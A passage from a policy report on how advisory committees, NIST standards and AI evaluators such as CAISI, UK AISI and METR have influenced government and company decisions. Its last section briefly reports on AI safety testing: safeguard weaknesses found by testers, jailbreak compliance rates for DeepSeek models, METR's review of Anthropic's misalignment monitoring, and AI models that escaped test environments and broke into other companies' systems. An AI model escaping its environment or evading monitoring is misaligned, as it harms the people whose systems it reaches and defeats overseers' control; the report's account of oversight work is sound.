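States and insurers had already begun to rely less on the committee. In September 2025 California, Oregon, Washington and Hawaii agreed to issue joint vaccine advice, and several north-eastern states formed a similar group. California rewrote its law to use ACIP's recommendations as of 1 January 2025, which its health department could then update. Massachusetts required insurers to cover the vaccines its health department recommends. AHIP, the insurers' trade association, said its members would cover every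 vaccine recommended as of 1 September 2025, free to patients, until the end of 2026. The American Academy of Pediatrics published its own schedule for children.

The reputational account predicts this reaction if people had trusted ACIP for its expertise and independence, not just its legal position. The reaction also shows how quickly a legal tie can become a problem for the legislators who wrote it. They had linked state laws to a named committee because they trusted its members, and the link remained when the members changed. California solved this by following the old committee's last recommendations.

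States can only partly replace the federal arrangement. They cannot regulate employers' self-funded health plans, which cover most people insured through work. The supply of vaccines for the Vaccines for Children program also depends on ACIP's list. The insurers' promise is voluntary and expires this month.

### Legal ties and the reward for replacing advisers

The records of the three committees support the view that advice is harder to reject when the law ties it more closely to the decision. British ministers overruled their council on nitrous oxide within three weeks, at little legal risk. EPA lost in court when it rejected CASAC's advice on fine particles without explaining itself adequately. Since 2008 it has kept the annual fine-particle limit and the primary ozone limit within a range that the committee, or some of its members, recommended. But it has departed from the advice on other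 limits. In 2024, for example, it left the 24-hour fine-particle limit at 35 micrograms, although most of the committee had recommended 25 to 30. Other things besides the duty to give reasons constrain EPA. It may not cite costs, states and health groups have the money to sue, and the court can compare the committee's written advice with the agency's explanation. A duty to give reasons would probably achieve less in Britain if ministers could satisfy it by saying that a ban sends the right message.

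A stronger legal tie also makes it more worthwhile to replace the advisers. Suppose an official disagrees with a committee and values getting their preferred decision at V. The legal tie forces the official to follow the advice with probability t. Replacing the advisers with allies takes time and brings criticism and lawsuits, a total burden of C. The official gains t × V by replacing them, and will do so when this is more than C.

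If V is 100 and C is 30, the official keeps the committee when t = 0.25, because replacing it would gain only 25. Independent advisers then win a quarter of the disputes. When t = 0.5, replacing the committee would gain 50, so the official replaces it and the independent advisers win none. Strengthening the tie beyond 0.3 therefore reduces their influence unless C also rises.

This model fits how officials have treated different committees. The FDA, which can usually choose whether to consult its drug committees, has mostly held fewer meetings. EPA and the health department cannot avoid their committees so easily, and they replaced the members. Officials who could ignore advice without consequence would have little reason to dismiss the people who gave it, so the dismissals are some evidence that the advice mattered.

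EPA dismissed its Science Advisory Board on the same day as CASAC and appointed new members to both in 2026. The agency must explain departures from CASAC's advice but has no comparable duty for the board's. Of the board's 37 new members, 21 are academics, according to Bloomberg Tax's *EPA Chief Zeldin Names New Members of Science Advisory Board* (2026). CASAC's seven new members include none of the academic researchers who usually dominate it. The model predicts this difference if EPA cared most about the committee whose advice counts in court, although seven appointments are too few to prove it.

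No administration dismissed the whole of CASAC before 2021 or the whole of ACIP before 2025, although CASAC's duties date from 1977 and ACIP's link to free vaccines from 1993. The strength of these legal ties does not explain the timing, because the legal incentive to dismiss members existed throughout. Instead, each dismissal seems to have made the next one easier to defend. When Regan dismissed all of CASAC's members in 2021, he gave the Trump administration a precedent for 2025, even though he reappointed two of them.

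Legislators who want a strong tie to last would therefore also have to make advisers harder to replace, for example by fixing their terms or letting outside bodies nominate members. The requirement for balance already makes replacement somewhat harder. Murphy's order removed both the new ACIP members and their votes, which made Kennedy's replacement of the committee much less useful to him. The committee has been unable to recommend anything since, so the order protected the old recommendations without restoring a working source of advice.

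## How voluntary standards became requirements

Lawmakers and regulators often give legal force to a technical document rather than to the people who wrote it, as California did with ACIP's earlier vaccine recommendations. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes many such documents but cannot make private companies follow them. Its advice on tall buildings led to requirements that building owners had opposed. Its cybersecurity and AI frameworks appear in more areas of law, but the state laws that cite them mostly reward companies for following them rather than requiring them to.

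### What NIST does

Congress founded NIST in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards, and it is now part of the Commerce Department. Its laboratories maintain the country's units of measurement, sell reference materials that other laboratories use to check their instruments, and study subjects from concrete to encryption. Its staff also write guidelines and sit on the private committees that produce most American technical standards. CAISSI, which tests AI models, is a small part of NIST.

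Congress gave NIST no general power to write rules for companies, inspect them or fine them, so companies can share data and engineers with NIST without handing evidence to their regulator. The main exception is that federal agencies must follow the information-security standards that NIST writes and the commerce secretary approves, though not for national security systems.

### Routes to legal force

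For NIST's work to bind anyone else, someone with legal authority has to adopt it.

| Route | Who gives the standard force | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Incorporation by reference | A regulator or legislature | State laws that adopt NIST's Handbook 44 set tolerances for shop scales and petrol pumps |
| Executive order | The president, for federal agencies | A 2017 order told agencies to use the Cybersecurity Framework |
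| Procurement terms | A government buyer | Defence contractors must protect sensitive data as NIST's Special Publication 800-171 prescribes |
| Safe harbour | A legislature | An Ohio law of 2018 protects companies that follow the Cybersecurity Framework |
| Model codes | A private code-writing body, then states and cities | Stairway rules for tall buildings |

How long a requirement lasts and how hard it is to avoid depend on how it was imposed. A president can revoke a predecessor's executive order in a day. A company can avoid procurement terms by giving up government work, though a defence manufacturer can hardly do that. Contract terms also do not guarantee compliance. For years the Defense Department let contractors vouch for their own security, but in November 2025 it began phasing in outside certification.

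When a federal agency incorporates a standard by reference, it adopts one particular edition. If the standards body revises the standard, the agency must write a new rule to adopt the revision, so the standards body cannot change the law on its own. Some state laws cite the "most recent version" of a standard, which does give the standards body that power.

### The World Trade Center investigation

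After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress gave NIST powers to investigate building failures, modelled on those of the NTSB. According to NIST's account of the work, the law also required it to promote its recommendations within the federal government and encourage other organisations to adopt them. But NIST's advice went mainly to private code-writers and local governments, which had no duty to reply.

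In June 2005, after nearly three years' work, NIST called on those bodies to make specific changes for tall buildings. Its final report on the twin towers made 30 recommendations, and a 2008 report on a third building, 7 World Trade Center, added one.

Stephen Szoke of the Portland Cement Association, an industry group, doubted that NIST's World Trade Center report would help. He said that professional bodies had already discussed and rejected many of its proposals, often because the data did not show a need for them, according to ENR's *Responses Begin to Federal World Trade Center Report Recommendations*.

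The most important target was the International Building Code, a model code that the International Code Council, a private association, revises every three years. Anyone can propose a change and argue for it at a public hearing, but only government representatives, mostly building and fire officials, cast the final votes. NIST paid the non-profit National Institute of Building Sciences to convene experts who turned recommendations into text the officials could vote on.

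The council approved a first group of changes for a 2007 supplement to the code. In September 2008 it approved 23 changes for the 2009 edition of its building and fire codes, according to NIST, and in May 2010 it approved another 17 for the 2012 edition. One recommendation could lead to several changes and another to none, so the 40 changes in these two main rounds do not show that every recommendation succeeded. The recommendations were relevant to about 37 national standards, codes and guidelines, many of them outside the model building codes.

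In 2008 the council also rejected nine proposals based on NIST's recommendations, so it approved 23 of 32, or 72 per cent. One of the nine concerned the subject of NIST's first recommendation, progressive collapse, in which a local failure brings down much of a building. In its status list, NIST (2011) directed that recommendation first to three engineering standards for loads, steel and concrete, which other private bodies write.

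Stairs were the most contested issue. The code now requires new buildings taller than 420 feet (128 metres), except blocks of flats, to have an extra exit stairway. The General Services Administration, which manages the federal government's buildings, joined private owners in opposing this as too expensive. The officials kept the requirement but let developers install specially protected evacuation lifts instead. A second rule made stairways in many new buildings 50 per cent wider. It lasted for one edition, and the 2012 code again allowed narrower stairs in buildings with sprinklers and a voice alarm system.

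Every state uses the International Building Code somewhere, though in some states cities and counties decide whether to adopt it. According to NIST, jurisdictions may adopt some or all of the code and generally adopt most of it. They also choose which edition to use, so some may not have adopted all 40 changes. The rules apply mainly to new construction, and few American cities build many towers above 420 feet.

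NIST probably changed what the code required. If Szoke was right, code-writers had rejected many of these ideas before, and they accepted a good number of them once NIST supplied the evidence and the wording. But the attacks also changed opinions. New York City passed its own safety law for tall buildings in 2004, before NIST finished, and the code council had set up a committee on terrorism-resistant buildings. Some changes would have followed without NIST, but the extra stairway, which reduced rentable space on every floor, would have been much harder to get adopted without a federal investigation to support it.

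### The smart-grid standards that FERC declined

A smart grid uses digital communication to manage the supply of electricity, which works only if equipment from different manufacturers can exchange data. In 2007 Congress told NIST to coordinate the necessary standards. Congress also told the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates electricity transmission between states, to begin making rules once FERC was satisfied that NIST's work had led to "sufficient consensus".

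In October 2010 NIST wrote to FERC that five families of standards were ready for regulators to consider (NIST, 2010). The International Electrotechnical Commission, a consensus standards body, had developed all five. FERC held technical conferences and asked for written comments. Commenters were "nearly unanimous" that FERC should not adopt the standards at that time, according to the passages of its order quoted by Richman (2011). They cited weaknesses in cybersecurity and the unintended consequences of adopting individual standards too early. On 19 July 2011 FERC found insufficient consensus and ended the proceeding.

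The engineers who wrote the standards had agreed on them, but the companies that would have to follow them did not agree that FERC should make them compulsory. The National Electrical Manufacturers Association (NEMA), some of whose members already sold products that met standards in NIST's catalogue, welcomed FERC's decision not to mandate them. NEMA said that it preferred voluntary adoption and that the decision was not a rejection of NIST's process. GoGeomatics' *FERC decides not to mandate NIST smart grid standards* (2011) reports that NIST also thought a mandate unnecessary, because it could influence the market by recommending the standards.

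Congress had meant the consensus test to stop FERC from imposing immature technology, and the concerns about security suggest that it may have done so here. But the test also gave the industry something close to a veto, because utilities had only to show that they disagreed. Building owners who disliked the extra stairway had to defeat it in a vote of public officials, and they lost.

### The Cybersecurity Framework

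In 2012 the Senate failed to pass a bill on the security of critical infrastructure such as power and water, after business groups objected that its standards would become regulation. In February 2013 President Obama instead ordered NIST to develop a voluntary framework with industry. NIST held public workshops and published the Cybersecurity Framework a year later. The framework sorts security work into five functions (identify, protect, detect, respond and recover) and lists outcomes for each, such as keeping an inventory of devices. It refers readers to existing standards for the details.

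Congress wrote NIST's role into law in December 2014 and kept the framework voluntary. It also barred government agencies from using information that companies shared with NIST for the project to regulate those companies.

In May 2017 President Trump ordered the head of every federal agency to use the framework to manage cybersecurity risk. This made a voluntary document mandatory for agencies, but earlier law already required them to apply NIST's much more detailed catalogue of security controls. The order mainly gave them a common way to assess and report risk. In 2018 the White House budget office published the results of the first assessment, rating the programmes of 71 of 96 agencies "at risk" or "high risk".

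States then gave legal protection to private companies that followed the framework. Ohio's law, in force since November 2018, gives a company a defence against certain lawsuits over a data breach if its security programme reasonably conforms to the framework or to one of several alternatives. Utah created a similar defence in 2021. Connecticut's law of the same year protects companies only from punitive damages.

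There is little evidence that any of this improved security. Federal agencies reported 35,277 security incidents in the 2017 fiscal year and 32,211 in 2023, but such counts depend on how many intrusions an agency notices. In 2020, inspectors general rated the security programmes of only seven of 23 large civilian agencies as effective, and Russian hackers entered at least nine federal agencies through software made by SolarWinds. GAO found in 2022 that the responsible agencies had worked out how widely companies used the framework in only three of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors. Most of the organisations GAO interviewed for an earlier review said the framework had helped them, but this is weak evidence because they were volunteers judging their own work.

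The incentives in a safe harbour also suggest a small effect, with the law mostly rewarding companies that were already careful. Suppose a company faces a 2 per cent chance each year of a lawsuit over a breach, and the safe harbour defence would save it $3 million. The protection is then worth $60,000 a year. That is enough to persuade a company that already follows the framework and needs only $20,000 of paperwork to prove it, but not one that would have to spend $200,000 a year on new controls, unless the controls save it money in other ways.

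### The AI Risk Management Framework

In January 2023, NIST published the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework that Congress had requested. The framework organises risk management into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) and sets no limit on how often a system may fail or how much harm it may do. The Generative AI Profile, a companion document published in July 2024, applies the framework to systems that produce text or images.

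#### Colorado

Colorado gave the framework its most important legal role. In May 2024 it passed the first comprehensive state AI law, which covered AI used in decisions on matters such as jobs, housing and loans. Companies had to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful differences in how a system treats protected groups. The law measured a company's risk programme partly against NIST's framework. According to Manatt's *Colorado Enacts Law Regulating High Risk AI*, it also gave a defence to companies that found and corrected a violation and followed the framework or a similar one.

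Colorado's AI Act never took effect. Businesses objected, and Governor Jared Polis had reservations from the start. In August 2025 legislators failed to agree on a rewrite and postponed the start from February to June 2026. On 9 April 2026 xAI sued to stop the law, and the federal Department of Justice intervened, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April. Polis signed a replacement on 14 May.

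The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), does not mention NIST. Companies must tell people when an automated system will materially influence an important decision about them, explain the system's part in an unfavourable result, and offer human review where commercially reasonable. Legislators dropped the general duty of reasonable care, so the law no longer needs a standard for what care is reasonable. The NIST defence is replaced by a period, usually 60 days, in which a company can correct a violation before the attorney general can sue. This provision expires in 2030.

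The replacement applies from 1 January 2027. In late October, when the attorney general's rules were still in draft, the US Chamber of Commerce asked for at least 12 months to comply (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). The attorney general's office had offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first.

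#### Texas

Texas still cites NIST in its law, which took effect on 1 January 2026. The law includes a defence for a defendant that discovers its own violation through an internal review while substantially complying with the "most recent version" of the Generative AI Profile, according to the text quoted by DLA Piper (2025). Substantial compliance with another recognised framework also qualifies.

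The defence is narrower than the term "safe harbour" suggests, because following the profile does not excuse a violation that someone else uncovers first. A company may not need the defence anyway, because the Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (2025) mainly bans intentional misconduct, such as designing a system to discriminate unlawfully or to encourage suicide. Worse effects on one group do not by themselves prove intent. The attorney general must also give a company 60 days to correct a violation before suing. The act therefore poses little legal risk to a company that carelessly deploys a biased hiring tool, and gives it little reason to adopt the profile.

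NIST wrote the profile under an executive order that President Biden issued in October 2023. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the profile remained in place, and five months later Texas's Republican governor signed a state law that cites its most recent version. Federal officials could therefore change the defence by having NIST revise the profile, without any vote in Texas. The Trump administration's AI plan of July 2025 called on NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change and diversity from the main framework.

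#### Other states and Congress

Colorado's retreat is part of a wider pattern. Levy (2026), in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are*, reports that state legislators have moved from broad laws on bias to narrower ones, despite Trump's warning in December 2025 not to regulate AI. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes how California, New York and Illinois now regulate the developers of the most powerful models through requirements for transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's law requires large developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards into their safety frameworks, but lets them choose the standards.

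Congress could still override these laws. In June, a bipartisan group in the House proposed pre-empting state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*), but Congress had passed no such measure by early December. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the midterm elections but thinks the new Congress could produce a federal standard. A federal law that cited NIST's framework would reach far more companies than the Texas law does, while one that only pre-empted state laws could remove the framework's clearest legal role.

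### New requirements and existing practice

A standard cited in a law may only describe what people were already doing. Comparing the legal requirement with common practice just before the law can show whether that is the case.

| NIST's work | Practice or law beforehand | What the law then required |
|---|---|---|
| Extra stairway in towers above 420 feet | Usually two stairways | A third stairway or evacuation lifts |
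| Cybersecurity Framework, for federal agencies | Agencies already had to apply NIST's security controls | A common method of assessing and reporting risk |
| Cybersecurity Framework, for Ohio companies | Practice varied widely | Nothing, but companies that follow it gain a defence |
| Smart-grid standards | Some manufacturers already sold conforming products | Nothing |
| Generative AI Profile, for Texas companies | Practice varied widely | Nothing, but companies that follow it can gain a narrow defence |

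Only the stairway rule clearly made private companies do something they had not been doing. Laws that mention NIST refer to the Cybersecurity Framework far more often than to the investigation of the twin towers, so counting those laws would suggest that the Framework had the greater effect.

### Do consensus standards ask too little?

One objection is that governments adopt these standards because industry has already made sure they require little. NIST compiled the Cybersecurity Framework largely from existing standards, in workshops that companies attended. The AI framework recommends that companies have a process for managing risk, but a company can follow the process and still release a harmful system. The building code partly fits the objection. The code council rejected the proposal on progressive collapse and soon reversed the one on wider stairs, and both could have added considerably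 to construction costs.

The extra stairway is the best evidence against the objection. Owners opposed it and a federal agency sided with them, but it still entered the code because public officials had the final vote. The objection is therefore strongest where the people who must follow a standard also decide whether to accept it. Even there, an undemanding standard may not be accepted. Manufacturers already met some of the smart-grid standards, but FERC still could not find enough support to require them.

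A modest standard can also change a good deal if a law makes it compulsory. Suppose 60 of the 100 companies in an industry already meet a standard that records ordinary good practice. If a regulator incorporates it by reference, the other 40 have to improve, but if a legislature offers it as a safe harbour, the 60 gain legal protection and the other 40 may decide that the protection isn't worth the cost of complying. The Cybersecurity Framework and the AI framework have mostly reached private companies through safe harbours, so their small measurable effect may come as much from legislators' choices as from NIST's caution.

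## What AI evaluators have changed so far

The Texas defence gives companies a small legal reason to read NIST's AI documents. They have no legal reason to act on what CAISI, NIST's AI testing centre, tells them about a particular model, and British developers are equally free to ignore UK AISI. But OpenAI and Anthropic fixed weaknesses that the two bodies found in 2025, which is the best evidence that either body has changed anything. In 2026 the US government delayed one major release and forced two other models off the market, but White House and Commerce Department officials made those decisions. CAISI's tests seem to have contributed more to ending the restrictions than to starting them.

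### Testing by agreement

The American and British governments set up their institutes in November 2023, without waiting for legislation. The American one was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025 and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until autumn 2026, when it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI.) The British institute is part of the government's science and technology department.

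CAISSI receives $10 million a year, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). That is about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget and half of what the Office of Technology Assessment cost in the 1990s, before adjusting for inflation.

Both institutes test models by agreement with the developers. NIST signed its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024, which let it examine major new models before and after release. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), those agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include every leading developer. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that Google, Microsoft and xAI made similar agreements in May 2026 and that the government updated the two older ones.

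A developer can decline to share a model with the testers, and it can release a model whatever they find. It does not have to respond to their findings, whereas the US transport secretary must respond to the NTSB's recommendations. The FDA's and EPA's committees advise regulators, but no American or British agency licenses AI models, so the institutes mostly advise developers, and the decisions they might change are mostly the companies' own.

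### Fixes to safeguards

In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of their work with the two institutes. OpenAI reported that the American testers had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on a user's behalf, and that it had fixed them within one business day. OpenAI also credited UK AISI with more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. Anthropic wrote that both institutes had tested the filters it uses to block dangerous requests and answers. It fixed the weaknesses they found and redesigned part of the system in response to one of them.

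These are the companies' own accounts, and both companies benefit from looking cooperative. But the sequence of events is unusually clear. In each case, the testers reported specific flaws the company did not know about, and the company changed its product soon afterwards. Other researchers might have found the same flaws eventually, perhaps after an attacker used them, so the testers at least made the fixes happen sooner.

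Like the seaplane manufacturer's new maintenance instructions, these fixes were cheap and the companies had no reason to resist them. It is much harder to tell what happens when a fix would be expensive or delay a launch, because the institutes publish no list of open and refused recommendations like the NTSB's, and the companies choose which successes to describe.

Counting blocked releases would be no better, because it would miss the fixes that developers make in response to testing. If testers find serious flaws in three of ten models and the developers fix all three before launch, all ten are released and the count is zero.

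### Executive Order 14409

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, had advanced hacking abilities. The announcement began the process that led to an executive order, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). Officials argued for weeks over how strict the order should be, and President Trump signed it on 2 June.

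The order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave several agencies 60 days to set up a system for testing the most capable models. They first had to develop classified benchmarks for advanced cyber capabilities and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects military networks, decides which models cross the threshold after consulting other officials.

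The agencies also had to design a voluntary arrangement with developers. A developer can ask whether its model is covered, and can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The order states that its section on this arrangement does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance of AI models.

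The order does not name CAISI. It required the agencies to consult the commerce secretary, acting through the director of NIST, but gave the NSA the power to classify a model. The Congressional Research Service notes that the order relies on existing appropriations and leaves each agency's role in building the benchmarks unclear.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. It proposes that government-funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models independently, and that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. Independent assessment would add time to a review that lasts at most 30 days, but the centres already have the secure buildings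 and specialist staff needed.

### The request to stagger GPT-5.6

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump signs Executive Order 14409 |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department imposes export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 25 June | News outlets report that the White House has asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 |
| 26 June | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies, and the Commerce Department lets selected cyber defenders use Mythos 5 again |
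| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts the export controls |
| 7 July | OpenAI announces that it will release GPT-5.6 publicly on 9 July |
| 3 August | A White House official says the voluntary testing framework is final |

Two White House offices made the request to OpenAI, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the president's science and technology policy office. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Stan's *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (2026) reports that OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman told his staff the government would approve access "customer by customer" during the preview. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) describes the arrangement more mildly, as a preview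 for partners "whose participation has been shared with the government".

The request changed what OpenAI did, and the public had to wait 13 days longer. Altman wrote publicly that the company had been planning an open launch, so its original plan is on record, which is rare in such cases.

Officials seem to have based the request on their judgement of the model's power rather than on a completed test. A source told Axios that the government intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. The administration had been able to preview the model for about a month, and OpenAI shared its assessment. Gold, in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*, reports that both sides considered the model "on par" with Mythos. But when Altman spoke to the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, on 24 June, Lutnick wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of the government had tested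 and approved it. He would have had little reason for this concern if the tests were already complete. The classified benchmarks were also not due until August.

OpenAI's assessment was less alarming than the comparison with Mythos suggests. It rated the model's cyber capability "High", below "Critical", the top level of its risk framework, because in tests the model could find vulnerabilities but could not carry out complete attacks on well-defended targets by itself. The officials may have given more weight to the similarity with Mythos or wanted to check for themselves.

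Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that CAISSI then did additional testing before the broad release, and that OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. OpenAI had said that the government supported a wider launch soon unless the extra testing raised concerns, so a bad result could have prolonged the delay. The tests evidently produced no such result, and the release came about when Altman had hoped, a couple of weeks after the preview. CAISSI's work may have done little more than confirm a date that both sides already expected.

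The White House and the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, disagree about whether the government approved anything. A White House official told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release a model. The Center calls the arrangement a licensing system in practice, because the export controls on Anthropic two weeks earlier showed what could happen to a company that did not cooperate. OpenAI had started working with the administration before those controls, so fear of them cannot explain all its cooperation. But according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), OpenAI accepted an unexpected list of about 20 customers and said publicly that such a process should not become "the long-term default". It would probably have bargained for more if it had felt entirely free to refuse.

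### The return of Fable 5

The export controls on Anthropic were binding. They barred foreign nationals, wherever they were, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic responded by switching both models off for everyone. On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers to use Mythos 5 again (Fortune, 2026), and it lifted the remaining controls four days later.

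According to Techopedia, Anthropic retrained a classifier that detects dangerous use to block a particular technique. CAISSI then verified that the classifier blocked the technique in more than 99 per cent of attempts, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

With a blocking rate of 99 per cent, a person who could make 100 independent attempts would get through at least once about 63 per cent of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), though a company can notice and suspend someone who keeps trying. Officials have to decide whether the rate that testers measure is good enough.

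This is the nearest CAISSI has come to influencing a binding government decision. Its test gave the Commerce Department a technical reason to lift the controls, and the department seems very unlikely to have lifted them so soon if the new filter had failed. But the department also had other considerations. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick said officials had spent the two weeks making sure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests. Anthropic had also argued that the problem was not serious, because researchers could produce the same behaviour with its older models and competitors' models. The department might eventually have accepted that argument without any test.

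The case also suggests that companies might take CAISI's voluntary tests more seriously than its legal position requires, because the centre belongs to the department that imposed the controls.

### Anthropic's own delay and METR's review

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay its latest model by six weeks, and perhaps longer if its safeguards were still inadequate in January. The company was also limiting employees' use of the model. Amodei explained that its classifiers for detecting misuse were not yet good enough for more capable models (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

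Amodei presented this as Anthropic's own decision, and no known finding by CAISSI or UK AISI prompted it. He suggested that Congress could give CAISSI the power to decide when developers should pause. At present, CAISSI can tell a company about a problem, but only the company can decide whether it justifies a delay.

A non-government evaluator, the non-profit METR, had criticised Anthropic's precautions six weeks earlier. It reviewed the company's claim that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm through misalignment, that is, by pursuing aims their developers did not intend. METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026) agreed with this conclusion as a best guess, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. It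 called Anthropic's report "far from adequate" as a basis for confidently ruling out misalignment. METR was also not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

METR also saw examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, which led it to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. In November Amodei wrote that Anthropic had held back full internal use of a model while it strengthened its monitoring and controls, and that METR and two other outside evaluators now had "employee-like access" to the company's models. These changes overlap with METR's criticism, which may have prompted them, but Anthropic also had an obvious reason to make them after the summer's security incidents, in which models from several companies escaped their test environments.

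METR has no more legal power than CAISI and similarly depends on companies' consent. The main difference in late 2026 is that METR has published a verdict criticizing Anthropic by name, so outsiders can compare the criticisms with what the company does next.

### Tests of Chinese models

CAISI has also published evaluations of Chinese models, which could affect policy because officials can restrict those models in ways they would hesitate to restrict American ones. In September 2025 it tested three DeepSeek models against four American ones. When testers used a common method of bypassing safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

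The best-known restrictions on DeepSeek came before CAISI's evaluation of the company's models. Texas barred DeepSeek's app from state devices in January 2025, and Reuters reported in March that bureaus of the Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, had barred it from theirs. In its July 2025 AI plan, the administration then told CAISI to evaluate Chinese models. In this case policy prompted the tests, and the results supported a position officials already held.

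In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees recommended barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, they warned that American companies were adopting the models widely and that removing them later would take years. It is unclear whether the chairs relied on CAISI's tests. Their argument about dependence would hold whatever the tests had found, so even if they had cited the tests, that would be weak evidence that the tests influenced them. A restriction on one model but not another, after the two scored differently, would be much better evidence.

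### The unpublished framework

The executive order set a deadline of 1 August for the testing framework. On 3 August a White House official said the details were final but did not explain what the government would measure or how it would report results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). Days earlier, OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems during tests.

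TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026) reports that the framework covers only "closed" models, whose developers keep control of them. The framework leaves out models that anyone can download, even though testing these before release would be especially valuable because nobody can withdraw them afterward. The likely reason is that the government has little power over Chinese developers, who publish many of the best downloadable models.

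The White House had not released the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News (2026). A coalition asked for its release that month, arguing that Congress needs to see the administration's approach while it considers its own rules (ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026)). Protect Democracy, a non-profit, had requested documents on the framework and the export controls under the Freedom of Information Act (*Combined FOIA Requests* (2026)). It sued and reached an agreement with the government in September, but the Office of the National Cyber Director declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

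Some secrecy is reasonable, because a published benchmark for hacking could help developers train models to pass it and help attackers choose a model. This does not justify secrecy about how the government selects trusted partners or what happens after a poor result. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* describes a CNBC report that Anthropic and OpenAI now need government approval for the lists of organisations that receive their most capable cybersecurity models. The White House says participation is voluntary. Unless the rules are published, outsiders cannot tell whether a company's place on a list, or a model's release date, depends on test results, security checks or political favour.

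The secrecy also makes the testers' influence impossible to measure. The FDA publishes its committees' votes and its own decisions, so researchers can at least count how often they match. For AI models, the public sees the release but not what the testers advised.

### A "morally binding" pact

On 29 September 2026, President Trump met the heads of leading AI companies, and Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". In its four points, the companies promised controls to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, enough authority for the staff who oversee them, third-party assessments, and a board-level committee to review reports on the controls (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

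The pact has no announced means of enforcement. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described it as a start. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, considers it a positive step towards self-regulation that leaves other questions open, according to Londono's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026).

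The pact could increase demand for independent testing, but the government has not said how it will monitor whether the companies keep their promises. If they choose and pay their own assessors, they will have more control over who examines their models than a drug company has over an FDA committee. It is also hard to credit the public evaluators with the agreement, because the companies' own disclosures had made safety a political issue. Anthropic's announcement about Mythos did so in the spring, and disclosures about models that had hacked into real systems did so over the summer. In both cases the developers knew about the danger first.

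### Losses at the two institutes

While the White House was expanding its role in AI testing, CAISI was losing staff and leaders. The government hired a director in April 2026 and dismissed him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since.

CAISSI has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular models perform. Those reports were the part of its work that could influence people beyond the developer and the administration, such as a company choosing between models or a legislator drafting a law. Members of Congress began asking about the halt in August, and OpenAI urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support. A developer might want a strong public tester because a favourable government report can reassure customers.

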